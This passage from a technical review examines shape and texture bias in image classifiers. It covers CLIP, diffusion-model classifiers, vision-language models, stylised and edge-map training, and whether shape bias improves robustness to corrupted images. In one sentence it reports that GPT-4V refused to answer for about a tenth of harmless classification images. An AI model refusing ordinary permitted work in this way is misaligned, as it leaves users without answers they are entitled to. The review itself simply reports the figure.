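Fine-tuning on ImageNet can also remove much of a model's preference for shape. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested a large CLIP model that classified images by comparing them with the names of the classes. Its shape bias was 59.8%, compared with 32.1% for a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. Both versions gave either the shape or the texture class for about 83% of the images, but shape answers fell from about 50% to 27% after fine-tuning, while texture answers rose from 34% to 56%. Dehghani and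 colleagues measured ViT-22B only after fine-tuning, so its 87% shape bias could be higher or lower than it was before.

### Classifying with an image generator

The classifiers discussed so far are discriminative, meaning they map an image directly to a probability for each class. A generative model instead learns what images of a given kind look like. For example, a text-to-image diffusion model learns to remove random noise from an image using a caption.

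The same model can classify an existing picture without further training. Jaini and colleagues add noise to the picture and have the model reconstruct it 16 times, once for each category, with captions such as "A bad photo of a cat". The category whose caption gives the reconstruction closest to the original is the answer. They repeat this with different amounts of noise and choose

$$\hat y=\arg\min_y\;\mathbb E_{\varepsilon,t}\left[w_t\,\lVert x-\tilde x(x_t,y,t)\rVert^2\right].$$

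Here $x$ is the original picture, $x_t$ is the picture with noise of strength $t$ and random pattern $\varepsilon$, and $\tilde x$ is the reconstruction for caption $y$. If the average error for the elephant-skinned cat is 0.20 with the caption for "cat", 0.22 with the one for "elephant" and higher with all the others, the model classifies it as a cat. The weight $w_t=e^{-7t}$ makes errors at low noise count most. An error at half strength ($t=0.5$) counts only 3% as much as the same error with almost no noise.

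The procedure approximates a probability calculation. If all categories are equally likely beforehand, the most probable category is the one whose caption makes the picture most probable, and a small reconstruction error corresponds roughly to a high probability.

Jaini and colleagues tested two diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion. They also tested Parti, which builds a picture from a sequence of tokens and gives the probability of the whole sequence directly, without any noise. The table compares them with CLIP:

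| | Width of the input image | Shape bias | Accuracy on the 17 sets | Error consistency with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 64 pixels | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 512 pixels | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 256 pixels | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one caption per class | 224 pixels | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 captions per class | 224 pixels | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |

All three generators scored within the 92% to 99% range of individual people. Imagen's errors were also the most human-like of any model so far, although people's errors still resembled one another's much more closely.

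The generators used one caption per class. With one caption, CLIP's shape bias was 80%, and the generators scored 12 to 19 points above that, compared with 35 or more above the figure in CLIP's other row. It is unclear why the captions mattered so much to CLIP. Gavrikov and colleagues tested a CLIP model of the same design with 80 captions, one caption and the bare class name, and its shape bias stayed between 60% and 61%. Their single caption did not contain the word "bad", which may be part of the explanation.

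Low image resolution is another possible cause of Imagen's 99%. Jaini and colleagues used only Imagen's first stage, which works on images 64 pixels wide, so they had to shrink the conflict images. Shrinking probably removed much of the fine texture. This can't explain the result for Stable Diffusion, whose input was 512 pixels wide.

The method is too slow for practical use, because the model has to reconstruct the picture many times for every possible class.

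### Why denoising might favour shape

Jaini and colleagues suggest that learning to remove noise makes a model rely more on shape. Random noise hides textures such as fur or gravel before it hides an animal's outline, so the model has to use the coarse structure that remains. When Imagen and Stable Diffusion reconstructed the conflict images, the results usually lacked the misleading texture. Across all the models compared, those that did better on blurred images also tended to have a higher shape bias (correlation 0.59).

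To test the idea, they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with the kind of noise that diffusion models learn from. Each training image $x$ became

$$x'=\alpha x+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\alpha^2$ takes a random value between 0 and 1. At $\alpha^2=0.5$, the photograph and the noise have equal weight. The network had a shape bias of 57%, compared with 21% after ordinary training. When the researchers also added noise to the test images, the score rose to 78%.

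The 57% is the better measure of what the network learned, because noise in the test images hides some of their texture too and so changes the test itself. That noise also lowered the network's accuracy on the 17 sets from 57% to 43%. The network had also trained for 300 passes instead of 90, which may account for part of the increase, as longer training did in the augmentation experiment by Hermann and colleagues.

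Noise is a good explanation for some of the shape bias in diffusion models, but it can't fully explain the shape bias of generators, because Parti scored 92% without it. Jaini and colleagues also tested CapPa, a pair of models that generate captions from images. These models had a higher shape bias than most discriminative models but a lower one than the three image generators. Learning to generate may therefore increase shape bias in itself, although CapPa and the image generators also learned from very large collections of captioned images.

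*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison by varying the training aim within one type of model, which is jointly trained to classify and generate images. The models' shape bias depended on the balance between the two aims. These models can also revise a picture in small steps before classifying it, making it more probable under the model. Depending on the balance, the revisions either moved the picture towards its texture or strengthened the shape bias. The purely generative version gave erratic answers, but only because its classification layer had never been trained.

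### Vision-language models and their image encoders

A vision-language model joins an image encoder, often a CLIP model, to a large language model. The encoder turns an image into a sequence of vectors, and the language model uses these and a question to generate an answer. Gavrikov and colleagues tested such models from 2023 and early 2024 on the conflict images, asking "Which option best describes the image?" and listing the 16 categories.

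Among the 19 models that followed the instructions, shape bias ranged from 47.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4V to 73.8% for a version of InstructBLIP. Most models scored higher than a plain CLIP encoder, and all scored far higher than an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. GPT-4V was also unusual in refusing to answer for about a tenth of the images. When the models wrote a short description instead of choosing from the list, their average shape bias was slightly higher (63.9% versus 61.6%), but many descriptions named none of the categories.

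The language model could simply pass on the encoder's preference. To find out, Gavrikov and colleagues tested the encoders alone, by matching each image directly with the names of the categories. They report shape bias and the share of images for which a model named either cue, and these two figures give the shape match and the texture match:

| | Shape match | Texture match | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
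| EVA-01-CLIP (encoder) | 58% | 29% | 66.4% |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 53% | 19% | 73.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (encoder) | 50% | 34% | 59.8% |
| LLaVA v1.5 13B | 51% | 29% | 64.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 41% | 32% | 56.0% |
| EVA-02-CLIP (encoder) | 54% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Emu2-Chat | 40% | 35% | 52.9% |

In each group the encoder comes first, followed by the models built on it. InstructBLIP named fewer shapes than its encoder, but its shape bias was seven points higher because the number of textures it named fell proportionally more. LLaVA v1.5 13B named slightly more shapes than its encoder and clearly fewer textures. Emu2-Chat and LLaVA-NeXT 34B had a lower shape bias than their encoders, mainly because they recognised fewer shapes. Adding a language model changed the balance between the cues, but these four cases give little evidence that it improved shape recognition.

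Gavrikov and colleagues argue that the encoder passes on both shape and texture cues and that the language model then suppresses one. The three models they examined assigned nearly all the probability to a single answer. LLaVA-NeXT 7B's two most probable answers included both the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases. If the encoder had passed on only one cue, rewording the question would have little effect on the answer.

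### How far a prompt can steer the answer

They tested this by asking the models to "identify the primary shape" or "the primary texture" in each image. Asking about texture usually changed the answers more than asking about shape, perhaps because the models already favoured shape under the neutral question. They then had another language model repeatedly write new prompts, using the shape bias and accuracy of each attempt as feedback. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 68% under the neutral question, and the best prompts they found gave values between 49% and 72%, with little change in how often its answer matched either the shape or the texture. The search and the test used the same images, so these prompts may not work as well on new ones.

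Instructions also have a limited effect on people's shape bias. In the original conflict experiment, telling participants to ignore the shape lowered it only from 96% to about 70%.

Changing the image affected shape bias much more than changing the question. LLaVA-NeXT 7B had a shape bias of 89.5% when noise was added to the image and 8.4% when the image was cut into small patches and shuffled. However, each alteration partly destroys one of the cues, so these results do not show what the model would do with both cues intact.

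The models in that study are now several generations old. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested newer ones from the Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4 families on seven kinds of conflict. None of these conflicts is between shape and texture. The closest one combines the coarse, blurred structure of one image with the fine detail of another. This test shows whether a model favours large forms over small ones, but coarse structure is not the same as shape, because sharp outlines are part of the fine detail.

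People chose the object in the coarse structure 79.5% of the time. No model did so more than 61% of the time, and the two Gemma models more often chose the object in the fine detail. These models therefore still weigh coarse and fine information clearly differently from people, although the human answers came from an online crowd rather than a controlled laboratory.

Prompts had a limited effect here too. Gavrikov and colleagues again searched for the best wording, this time with separate classes for the search and the test. In the four models they steered, the best prompts raised the share of answers for the coarse object to at most 67.5% and for the fine detail to at most 66.7%. By contrast, asking about the left or right half of a picture worked almost perfectly. Linear probes identified the objects in the left and right halves from the models' activations with at least 96% accuracy, but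 the coarse and fine objects with at most 72%. This suggests that prompts had a limited effect because less information about the coarse and fine objects reached the language model in a form that a prompt could select.

In two models, 32 learned vectors were added to the patches inside the image encoder, and the rest of the model was left unchanged. The vectors raised the share of answers giving the coarse object to about 99%, and the share giving the fine detail to between 87% and 99%. The encoder could therefore pass on either kind of information, but a text prompt could not make it do so.

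### OpenCLIP and DINOv2

The conflict test and the cue-by-cue test of Kim and colleagues give different results for large encoders. Kim and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned images, and DINOv2, trained on 142 million unlabeled images. They froze each encoder and trained a linear ImageNet classifier on top of it.

On the conflict images, only one of the three OpenCLIP models differed significantly from an even split between shape and texture. On REFINED-BIAS, which presents each cue separately, all three favoured shape. The DINOv2 models favoured shape on both tests. Kim and colleagues reason that training on captions should encourage a model to attend to the object more than to its surface, and conclude that the conflict test misses a real preference for shape in OpenCLIP.

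That argument is partly circular. A model can recognise shapes better than textures when it sees them separately and still split its choices between them when they conflict, in which case both tests are right. The linear classifier may also have shifted OpenCLIP towards texture, since the classifier was trained on ImageNet labels, and fine-tuning CLIP on the same labels had that effect.

They also found that, in both families, the more accurate models were more sensitive to both shape and texture. This finding doesn't depend on which test is better. If it holds more widely, models don't become less sensitive to texture as they get larger and better, and a rising shape bias is only part of how they change.

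### Data, captions, augmentation or size

Model size alone is a poor explanation for shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues compared two EVA-02-CLIP encoders and found a lower shape bias in the one with eight billion weights (56.6%) than in the one with five billion (62.5%). The larger encoder recognised slightly fewer shapes and more textures. The researchers also found no link between language model size and shape bias. In the 2026 study by Gavrikov and colleagues, larger models ignored misleading words written across a picture much more often, but their preference between coarse structure and fine detail stayed fairly stable.

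Training on captions raises shape bias in some architectures but not others. A ResNet-50 trained on captions as part of CLIP had a shape bias of 20.8%, slightly below the 22.2% of the usual ImageNet version. The ConvNeXts tested by Vishniakov and colleagues scored much higher with captions than with labels, so the ResNet-50 result does not hold for all CNNs. Captions are also not necessary for a high shape bias, since ViT-22B reached 87% with labels alone.

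Geirhos and colleagues investigated why CLIP resembled people so closely in their 2021 comparison. The amount of data was probably not the reason, because Noisy Student had learned from a similar number of images and its errors were much less like people's. To test whether better labels explained CLIP's advantage, they used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. This network was no more robust than one trained on the usual labels. The ResNet-50 version of CLIP also did very badly on altered images. They concluded that CLIP's results depend on the combination of its architecture and its training objective. But the comparison with Noisy Student is confounded, because Noisy Student learned from labels predicted by another network, while CLIP learned from captions on the web.

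The evidence is clearest for augmentation, because researchers can change it while holding the rest constant. Geirhos and colleagues found that SimCLR was more robust than other self-supervised networks, but a supervised network with the same augmentations was just as robust. Training with noise raised a ResNet-50's shape bias to 57%, and the developmental visual diet of Lu and colleagues produced a shape bias of 90% with only 1.5 million images. A high shape bias therefore does not require billions of images. That much data may still be sufficient to produce one, but no experiment described here increases the amount of data while keeping the model, its resolution and its augmentations the same. ViT-22B, for example, differs from a ViT with a shape bias of 42% in both size and amount of training data.

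### What a near-human score leaves open

A shape bias of 99% means that when Imagen named one of the two cues, it almost always chose the shape. The score doesn't measure how many shapes Imagen recognised. Kim and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of ordinary ResNets from 32 bits to as few as 2. The networks became less accurate and less sensitive to both cues, yet their shape bias on the conflict images rose, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a network's vision is more like a human's.

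People often can't make out the textures in the conflict images. Participants in the survey by Kim and colleagues named only 42% of the textures correctly. A model that receives the images at a width of 64 pixels may match the human score because it also misses many textures, rather than because it weighs two visible cues as a person would.

A high shape-bias score also does not establish that a model uses global shape. The visual anagrams are a better test of that. Gavrikov and colleagues cite other work which found that vision-language models largely miss shapes formed by the layout of a scene, which people see easily. Testing Imagen and ViT-22B on the anagrams would show whether the models with the highest shape bias also recognise an object from the arrangement of its parts.

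## Whether a stronger shape bias makes networks robust to changed images

The full title of the 2018 paper by Geirhos and colleagues adds that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". A network is robust if it stays accurate when images change, for example through fog, camera noise or a switch from photographs to drawings. The argument for robustness has three premises:

- Ordinary changes to an image, such as noise, rain and snow, damage texture more than shape.
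- A network with a higher shape bias uses shape when it classifies the changed images.
- Training on Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) makes networks more robust because it shifts their bias towards shape, and not for some other reason.

If all three are true, any method that raises shape bias should also make a network more robust.

Some researchers use "robustness" in a sense that makes it nearly true by definition that a stronger shape bias improves it. Li and colleagues, who raised shape bias by keeping only the strongest activations, use it to mean resistance to misleading textures. The disputed claim is about changes such as noise and snow, which do not combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

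### Fewer errors after stylised training

The best evidence in the 2018 paper comes from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation photographs, each at five strengths. If $E_{s,c}$ is a network's error rate on corruption $c$ at strength $s$, its corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c=100\times\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. If AlexNet misclassifies 80% of the noisy images and another network misclassifies 60%, the other network's corruption error is 75. For each of four ResNet-50s, the table gives the average error within each group of corruptions. Shape-ResNet was trained on SIN and ImageNet together and then on ImageNet alone.

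| Training | Shape bias | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21.4% | 81.3 | 80.3 | 68.8 | 77.5 | 76.7 |
| SIN | 81.4% | 72.2 | 86.1 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 77.3 |
| SIN and ImageNet | 34.7% | 67.0 | 75.4 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 69.3 |
| Shape-ResNet | 20.5% | 76.8 | 77.9 | 67.2 | 74.2 | 73.8 |

Training on both collections lowered the error on 13 of the 15 corruptions, even though none of them appeared in training. The exceptions were zoom blur and increased brightness, on which the network did about one point worse. Geirhos and colleagues had found earlier that training a network on one kind of distortion generally does not make it robust to others.

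However, networks with a stronger shape bias did not consistently make fewer errors. The SIN network had by far the highest shape bias of the four but made slightly more errors than the ordinary network. Shape-ResNet had the lowest shape bias and made fewer errors than the ordinary network.

This comparison puts the SIN network at a disadvantage, because it is 16 points less accurate on unaltered photographs and so makes many errors that corruption didn't cause. Another measure is the share of its normal accuracy that each network keeps on corrupted images. The ordinary network kept 54%, Shape-ResNet 57%, the jointly trained network 63% and the SIN network 66%, based on accuracies that Gavrikov and Keuper measured on a version of ImageNet-C with 19 corruptions. This order fits the argument better. But the jointly trained network, with a shape bias of 35%, already showed about three-quarters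 of the improvement, and the SIN network, with a shape bias of 81%, kept only three points more. A network that recognises only the easier photographs may also keep more of its accuracy because those photographs are harder to spoil.

Geirhos and colleagues also compared the SIN network with the ordinary one on several distortions that grew gradually stronger, including two kinds of noise and reduced contrast. The SIN network did better on almost all of them, again with the exception of blur, and came close to human accuracy.

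Simpler changes to training have a similar effect on drawings. Hermann and colleagues tested their networks on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains hand-drawn sketches of all the ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 22.4% after ordinary training and 30.5% with all their alterations and longer training, while shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2%. Colour distortion alone raised accuracy to 28.1%, accounting for 70% of the total gain in accuracy but only 15% of the gain in shape bias. Sketches usually have little colour, so learning to do without colour may explain most of the improvement. The later alterations also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by almost six points, which could hide some further benefit.

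### Whether ordinary changes damage texture more than shape

There is good evidence that blur damages texture more than shape. Burgert and colleagues found that Gaussian blur left about 35% of the texture in 800 photographs, by their measures of fine detail, and 66% of the shape, by their measures of edges. Noise seems to have a similar effect. When Jaini and colleagues added it to the conflict images, a network's shape bias rose, presumably because the noise hid some of the texture.

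The SIN network did worst on blurred images, even though blur should be the corruption on which a shape-biased network has its greatest advantage. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain an unusual amount of fine detail and that the network came to rely on sharp edges. This explanation is reasonable, but it implies that the network's preference for shape was partly a preference for crisp local contours, which blur destroys along with textures such as fur.

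Other changes damage shape more than texture. The elastic distortion in ImageNet-C, for example, bends contours. Outside the benchmarks, a cat that curls up or sits half behind a sofa has the same fur but a very different outline, which would put a network that depended on the outline at a disadvantage.

The premise also depends on shape identifying the class. In *Shape-Biased CNNs Are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) used a version of ImageNet with balanced categories and found that shape is not always the better cue for telling categories apart. They then built a network with separate shape and texture features and trained a final stage to weight the two for each image. They report that this network was more robust than earlier methods to corruptions, attacks, and changes of style and dataset. Their result suggests that robustness can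 come from using the cue that suits each image, without a fixed preference for shape.

Outside everyday photographs, shape may be even less useful. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five datasets from each of three fields: ordinary computer vision, medical imaging and remote sensing (aerial and satellite pictures). They suppressed one cue at a time and rescaled the results, because the datasets have different numbers of classes:

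$$\text{relative accuracy}=\frac{a_{\text{altered}}-a_{\text{chance}}}{a_{\text{original}}-a_{\text{chance}}}.$$

If guessing gives 10%, for example, a fall from 90% to 50% leaves a relative accuracy of 0.5.

On ordinary photographs, shuffling small tiles of the image hurt the networks' performance by far the most, while smoothing texture or removing colour had little effect. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed two cues at once, the networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour.

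The remote-sensing networks lost much more accuracy without texture. Many of their classes, such as fields and residential areas, are patterns spread over the ground and have no characteristic outline. These networks also depended on colour, probably because it indicates the type of land cover. The medical networks varied more from dataset to dataset, but most relied heavily on colour, which is often diagnostic in pictures of skin or stained tissue. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which have no colour.

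These measurements show which features networks used on clean images in each field. Burgert and colleagues did not test whether a stronger shape bias helps or harms networks on corrupted images. But a network that ignores texture cannot distinguish two kinds of land that differ only in texture, whether the image is clean or corrupted. Burgert and colleagues also cite Adriano Lucieri and colleagues, who studied photographs of skin lesions and warn that pushing a network towards shape could be counterproductive.

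### Whether a shape-biased network uses shape on a changed image

The shape bias score is calculated from clean conflict images, so it does not measure how well a network recognizes a truck photographed in a snowstorm. A network could score highly because it has learned to ignore texture, and still lack other useful cues when snow covers half the truck's contours.

Lu and colleagues warn that a network can score high on the conflict test without processing shape. Stylised training helped little with the large shapes hidden in their scenes or with the visual anagrams, so it probably strengthens mainly the use of local shape.

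*Shift from Texture-Bias to Shape-Bias* uses this weakness to defend the original argument. The paper still holds that texture bias is partly why CNNs are vulnerable to noise, but it argues that training on images with heavily altered textures usually fails to produce truly shape-biased networks because the shapes in those images are not varied enough. It proposes deforming the shapes as well. If this is right, the poor results of some networks with high shape-bias scores are not evidence against the value of shape. However, the claim is then about an ability that the usual score does not measure, so a high score is no longer a reason to expect a network to be robust.

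Researchers could test the premise directly by applying cue suppression to corrupted photographs. They would take noisy photographs that both an ordinary network and a shape-biased one still classify correctly, disrupt the remaining shape, and compare how much accuracy each network loses.

### Edge maps separate the bias from the stylised images

If training on stylised images raises both shape bias and robustness, the increased shape bias could be making the network more robust, or the images could be producing the two effects separately. Both explanations fit any network trained on stylised images, but only the first predicts that a network will also be more robust if it acquires its shape bias in some other way.

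Mummadi and colleagues created such a network by training on edge maps, which involve no painted styles. Even without random feature statistics, the network trained on edge maps gave slightly more shape answers on 400 conflict images than one trained on stylised images (155 against 144).

They then took stylised training apart. One set of images applied the styles of paintings to edge maps, so that the network saw varied styles without any natural texture. Another laid those stylised edge maps over the original photographs:

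$$I=(1-\alpha)\,I_{\text{stylised edges}}+\alpha\,I_{\text{photograph}},\qquad\alpha=0.5.$$

The result is a recognisable photograph that keeps its natural texture under a layer of painted contours. The table shows how each network classified 100 conflict images and gives its average accuracy over the 15 corruptions and five strengths of ImageNet-C. All the networks were also trained on ordinary photographs and were about equally accurate on them, so, unlike with the SIN network of Geirhos and colleagues, differences in basic ability do not complicate the comparison.

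| Additional training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised images | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised images | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Stylised edge maps over photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

(Two of the shape counts differ by a few images from those given earlier, which come from another table in the same paper.)

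Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The most robust network was trained on the overlaid images, and only the ordinary network gave fewer shape answers. Adding edge maps to stylised training nearly doubled the number of shape answers but lowered robustness by six points.

The comparison between edge maps and overlaid images counts against the causal explanation even if shape bias is measured by the usual ratio instead of by counting shape answers. The network trained on edge maps had a higher shape bias than the one trained on overlaid images (75% against 63%), but was 17 points less accurate on corrupted images. The two networks gave about the same number of texture answers (15 and 13), so the difference in accuracy is also hard to explain by one network having learned to ignore texture more. That explanation might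 otherwise seem to fit the network trained on stylised images, which gave almost no texture answers and therefore has the highest shape bias in the table, 94%.

The edge-map network's higher shape bias also shows up outside the conflict test. Mummadi and colleagues took photographs that all their networks recognised, cut each into 64 tiles and shuffled the tiles. Among networks that also trained with random feature statistics, those trained on photographs still recognised 31% of the shuffled pictures, compared with 18% for stylised images and 11% for edge maps. By this measure, the edge-map network depended most on how the parts of a photograph fit together.

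The average conceals some gains. On four of the corruptions, the results before and after adding edge maps were:

| | Photographs | With edge maps |
|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 61.3% | 67.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 43.0% | 44.5% |
| Frost | 66.6% | 61.0% |
| Pixelation | 78.5% | 70.9% |

Training on the thin black-and-white lines of edge maps may teach a network to depend on crisp edges, which pixelation breaks into steps. That dependence could hurt the network enough to cancel out any benefit from a stronger shape bias. The experiment shows that raising shape bias is not enough to make a network robust, but it does not show that shape bias contributes nothing.

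The result for edge maps held only partly in four further designs, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Training on edge maps lowered accuracy on corrupted images in all four, but in two of them it produced fewer shape answers than training on stylised images did. Results were more consistent for the network trained on edge maps and then stylised images, which gave more shape answers than the stylised network in every design but was always less robust. The same happened with 200 classes, where its accuracy on corrupted images was 47.7%, compared with 52.4% for the stylised network. Training on overlaid images beat training on stylised ones only in the original ResNet-18, but came close in the other designs.

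### What stylised images might contribute instead

Mummadi and colleagues regard stylisation as a strong form of augmentation. The altered pictures vary enormously in appearance but stay close enough to real photographs for what a network learns from them to apply to those too. Stylised edge maps vary just as much but have lost the natural texture, which would explain why they help less. Robustness fell when the researchers changed $\alpha$ so that either the photograph or the stylised edges dominated. Taking styles from other photographs in the training set worked almost as well as taking them from paintings.

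They also repeated their experiment with the normalisation layers, this time adjusting the layers on images with the same corruption as the test images. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 77.3% on blurred images and from 66.6% to 81.0% on frosted ones. This method requires knowing the corruption in advance, but the results suggest that a network trained on photographs already has features that could help it recognise blurred images and gives them too little weight. The adjustment may again have created some of the useful features, however.

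Varied appearance cannot be the whole explanation, because the labels matter as well. Gavrikov and Keuper tested the networks that Li, Yu and colleagues had trained on combined pictures, such as a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon, labelled by shape, by texture or by both:

| Labels for the combined pictures | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| No combined pictures | 21% | 41.1% |
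| Texture | 20% | 41.8% |
| Shape | 28% | 47.6% |
| Both | 26% | 48.3% |

The three networks were trained on the same kind of picture, but the one with texture labels gained almost nothing. Changes of style seem to help a network only if it learns that they don't change the class. This brings the augmentation account closer to the original argument, since stylised training was partly meant to teach networks to disregard style. The network trained with labels for both cues did slightly better than the one trained with shape labels alone, so it did not have to stop using texture to become more robust. These two networks gained only five to seven points of shape bias, but both did slightly better on this test than the one trained on SIN and ImageNet together, which has a shape bias of 35% and an accuracy of 46.9%.

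### Comparisons across many networks

Gavrikov and Keuper tested whether shape bias predicts robustness in general. Their 48 networks are all ResNet-50s trained without outside data, so differences in architecture cannot produce a false correlation. They grouped their tests into ordinary photographs, robustness (two sets of corruptions and one of unusually difficult photographs), changes of medium, and deliberate attacks. They then used rank correlation, which measures whether networks that rank high on shape bias also rank high on a test.

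The only regular pattern Gavrikov and Keuper found was the decline in accuracy on ordinary photographs. The adversarially trained networks followed a different trend from the rest. Across the other networks, shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on changes of medium but not with robustness to corruptions. They conclude that shape bias does not explain how well a network generalises overall.

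Six of their networks illustrate the exceptions. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of ImageNet objects, such as cartoons, paintings and toys. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced it in 2021 together with DeepAugment, which alters photographs by passing them through an image-processing network with distorted weights. AugMix blends several altered copies of a photograph. The last row shows a network trained with a modern recipe designed for high accuracy.

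| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21% | 41.1% | 36.2% | 24.1% |
| SIN | 81% | 39.8% | 40.2% | 30.1% |
| SIN and ImageNet | 35% | 46.9% | 41.6% | 29.7% |
| Shape-ResNet | 21% | 43.6% | 38.9% | 26.9% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52% | 59.5% | 46.8% | 32.6% |
| Modern recipe | 17% | 50.0% | 41.6% | 28.4% |

Stylised training helps with renditions and sketches, in which the usual textures are missing or wrong. The SIN network beat the ordinary network on both, despite its poor accuracy on photographs. This is the best support in the comparison for the argument that a stronger shape bias makes networks robust. But the network trained with the modern recipe, which had a lower shape bias than the ordinary network, matched the network trained on SIN and ImageNet on ImageNet-R and beat it on ImageNet-C. The network trained with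 both DeepAugment and AugMix did best on all three tests, with a shape bias well below that of the SIN network.

The correlation with changes of medium is also partly circular, because one of the three tests in that group consists of stylised ImageNet photographs, the same kind of pictures the SIN network was trained on. That network recognised 91% of them, compared with 37% for the ordinary network.

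Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, varied only the augmentation. They trained 39 ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes, adding one kind of altered image to each network's training data, and tested them on the 17 sets from the 2021 comparison between people and networks. As shape bias increased, accuracy usually rose on the five sets of sketches, silhouettes and other changes of style, but fell on the twelve sets with noise, blur and similar distortions. Part of the rise is automatic, because the five sets include the conflict images, for which the correct answer is the shape.

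The fall is harder to reconcile with the original argument, which was mainly about noise and bad weather. Golpayegani and colleagues also found that some augmentations with no obvious connection to shape or texture helped. Shifting photographs sideways raised accuracy from 28.9% to 33.2% on the style sets and from 43.0% to 46.8% on the others, perhaps because objects in ImageNet are usually near the centre. Part of this gain may be because each augmented network trained on twice as many images as the baseline.

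### Photographs taken in other circumstances

Deployed classifiers encounter ordinary photographs that differ subtly from their training images more often than they encounter synthetic corruptions or cartoons. Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements include two collections of such photographs. ImageNet-v2 contains photographs gathered about a decade after the original ImageNet images, using the same procedure, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that networks trained on ImageNet are especially likely to misclassify.

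| Training | ImageNet-v2 | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.1% | 0.0% |
| SIN | 48.6% | 2.4% |
| SIN and ImageNet | 62.4% | 1.9% |
| Shape-ResNet | 64.7% | 2.2% |
| Modern recipe | 69.6% | 16.7% |

On the new photographs, the jointly trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Shape-ResNet gained a point and a half, but it has no extra shape bias and was already a little more accurate on the original validation set. The ordinary network's score of zero on ImageNet-A exaggerates the benefit of stylised training, because ImageNet-A was built from photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Another ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 1.9%, about the same as the stylised networks.

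Only strongly texture-biased networks made substantial progress on ImageNet-A, but not all of them did. The network with the lowest shape bias (13%) reached only 6.4%. Better training recipes probably improve many features at once, and they happen to leave shape bias low. Stylised training, by contrast, has not clearly helped with natural photographs.

### The developmental visual diet

The strongest recent evidence for a link comes from Lu and colleagues, who trained networks on images that imitate a child's maturing eyesight. They compared DVD-B, the balanced version of this method, with an ordinary ResNet-50 on 16 kinds of degradation, each at five strengths. The 16 comprised four kinds each of noise, blur, weather effects and faults in image quality, such as JPEG compression. Averaged over three training runs, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the ResNet-50 for noise, blur and weather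 at the higher strengths, and three to four times as accurate for faults in image quality.

Lu and colleagues also blurred pictures of objects and faces by increasing amounts and compared the networks with 20 people. The ordinary network's accuracy collapsed as the blur increased, while DVD-B's declined gradually, roughly as people's did. In the original results, blur was the main weakness of SIN training, and DVD-B does not share it. DVD-B is trained on blurred pictures, so its success with blur is less surprising than its success with noise and snow, which its training images do not contain.

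Separating the three parts of the method strengthens the case that shape bias makes networks robust. Imitating the development of contrast sensitivity raised shape bias far more than blur did, and it also brought the largest gains in robustness, against most kinds of degradation. Blur and colour on their own helped with some blurred images and with JPEG compression, but did little against noise or bad weather.

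But the contrast filter could cause both effects directly. It deletes the weakest waves in an image, so the network has to learn from the strong ones. Noise spread evenly over all frequencies hides weak waves before strong ones, so a network that relies on strong waves will tolerate it, whether or not those waves describe an object's shape. Strong waves mostly carry an object's overall structure, so the same training would also raise shape bias.

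Lu and colleagues have already trained networks that could help decide between these explanations. One network saw the stages of development in random order. It saw the same range of degraded images as the network trained in the natural order, but ended with a lower shape bias. If the two networks are equally robust, the degraded images would explain the robustness and the extra shape bias would not. If the random-order network is less robust by a similar margin on noise, blur and weather, shape bias would be a more plausible cause, although the order of training could still affect both shape bias and robustness.

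## Shape bias and adversarial attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small, usually invisible change to an image that an attacker computes to make a network misclassify it. Noise and snow alter an image in the same way whichever network classifies it, whereas an attacker searches for the change that most increases the error of one particular network. A network can therefore classify snowy images well and still fail under attack.

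It is well established that training a network to withstand adversarial attacks raises its shape bias as measured by the conflict test. There is only weak evidence that raising shape bias by other means helps a network withstand these attacks.

### How attacks and adversarial training work

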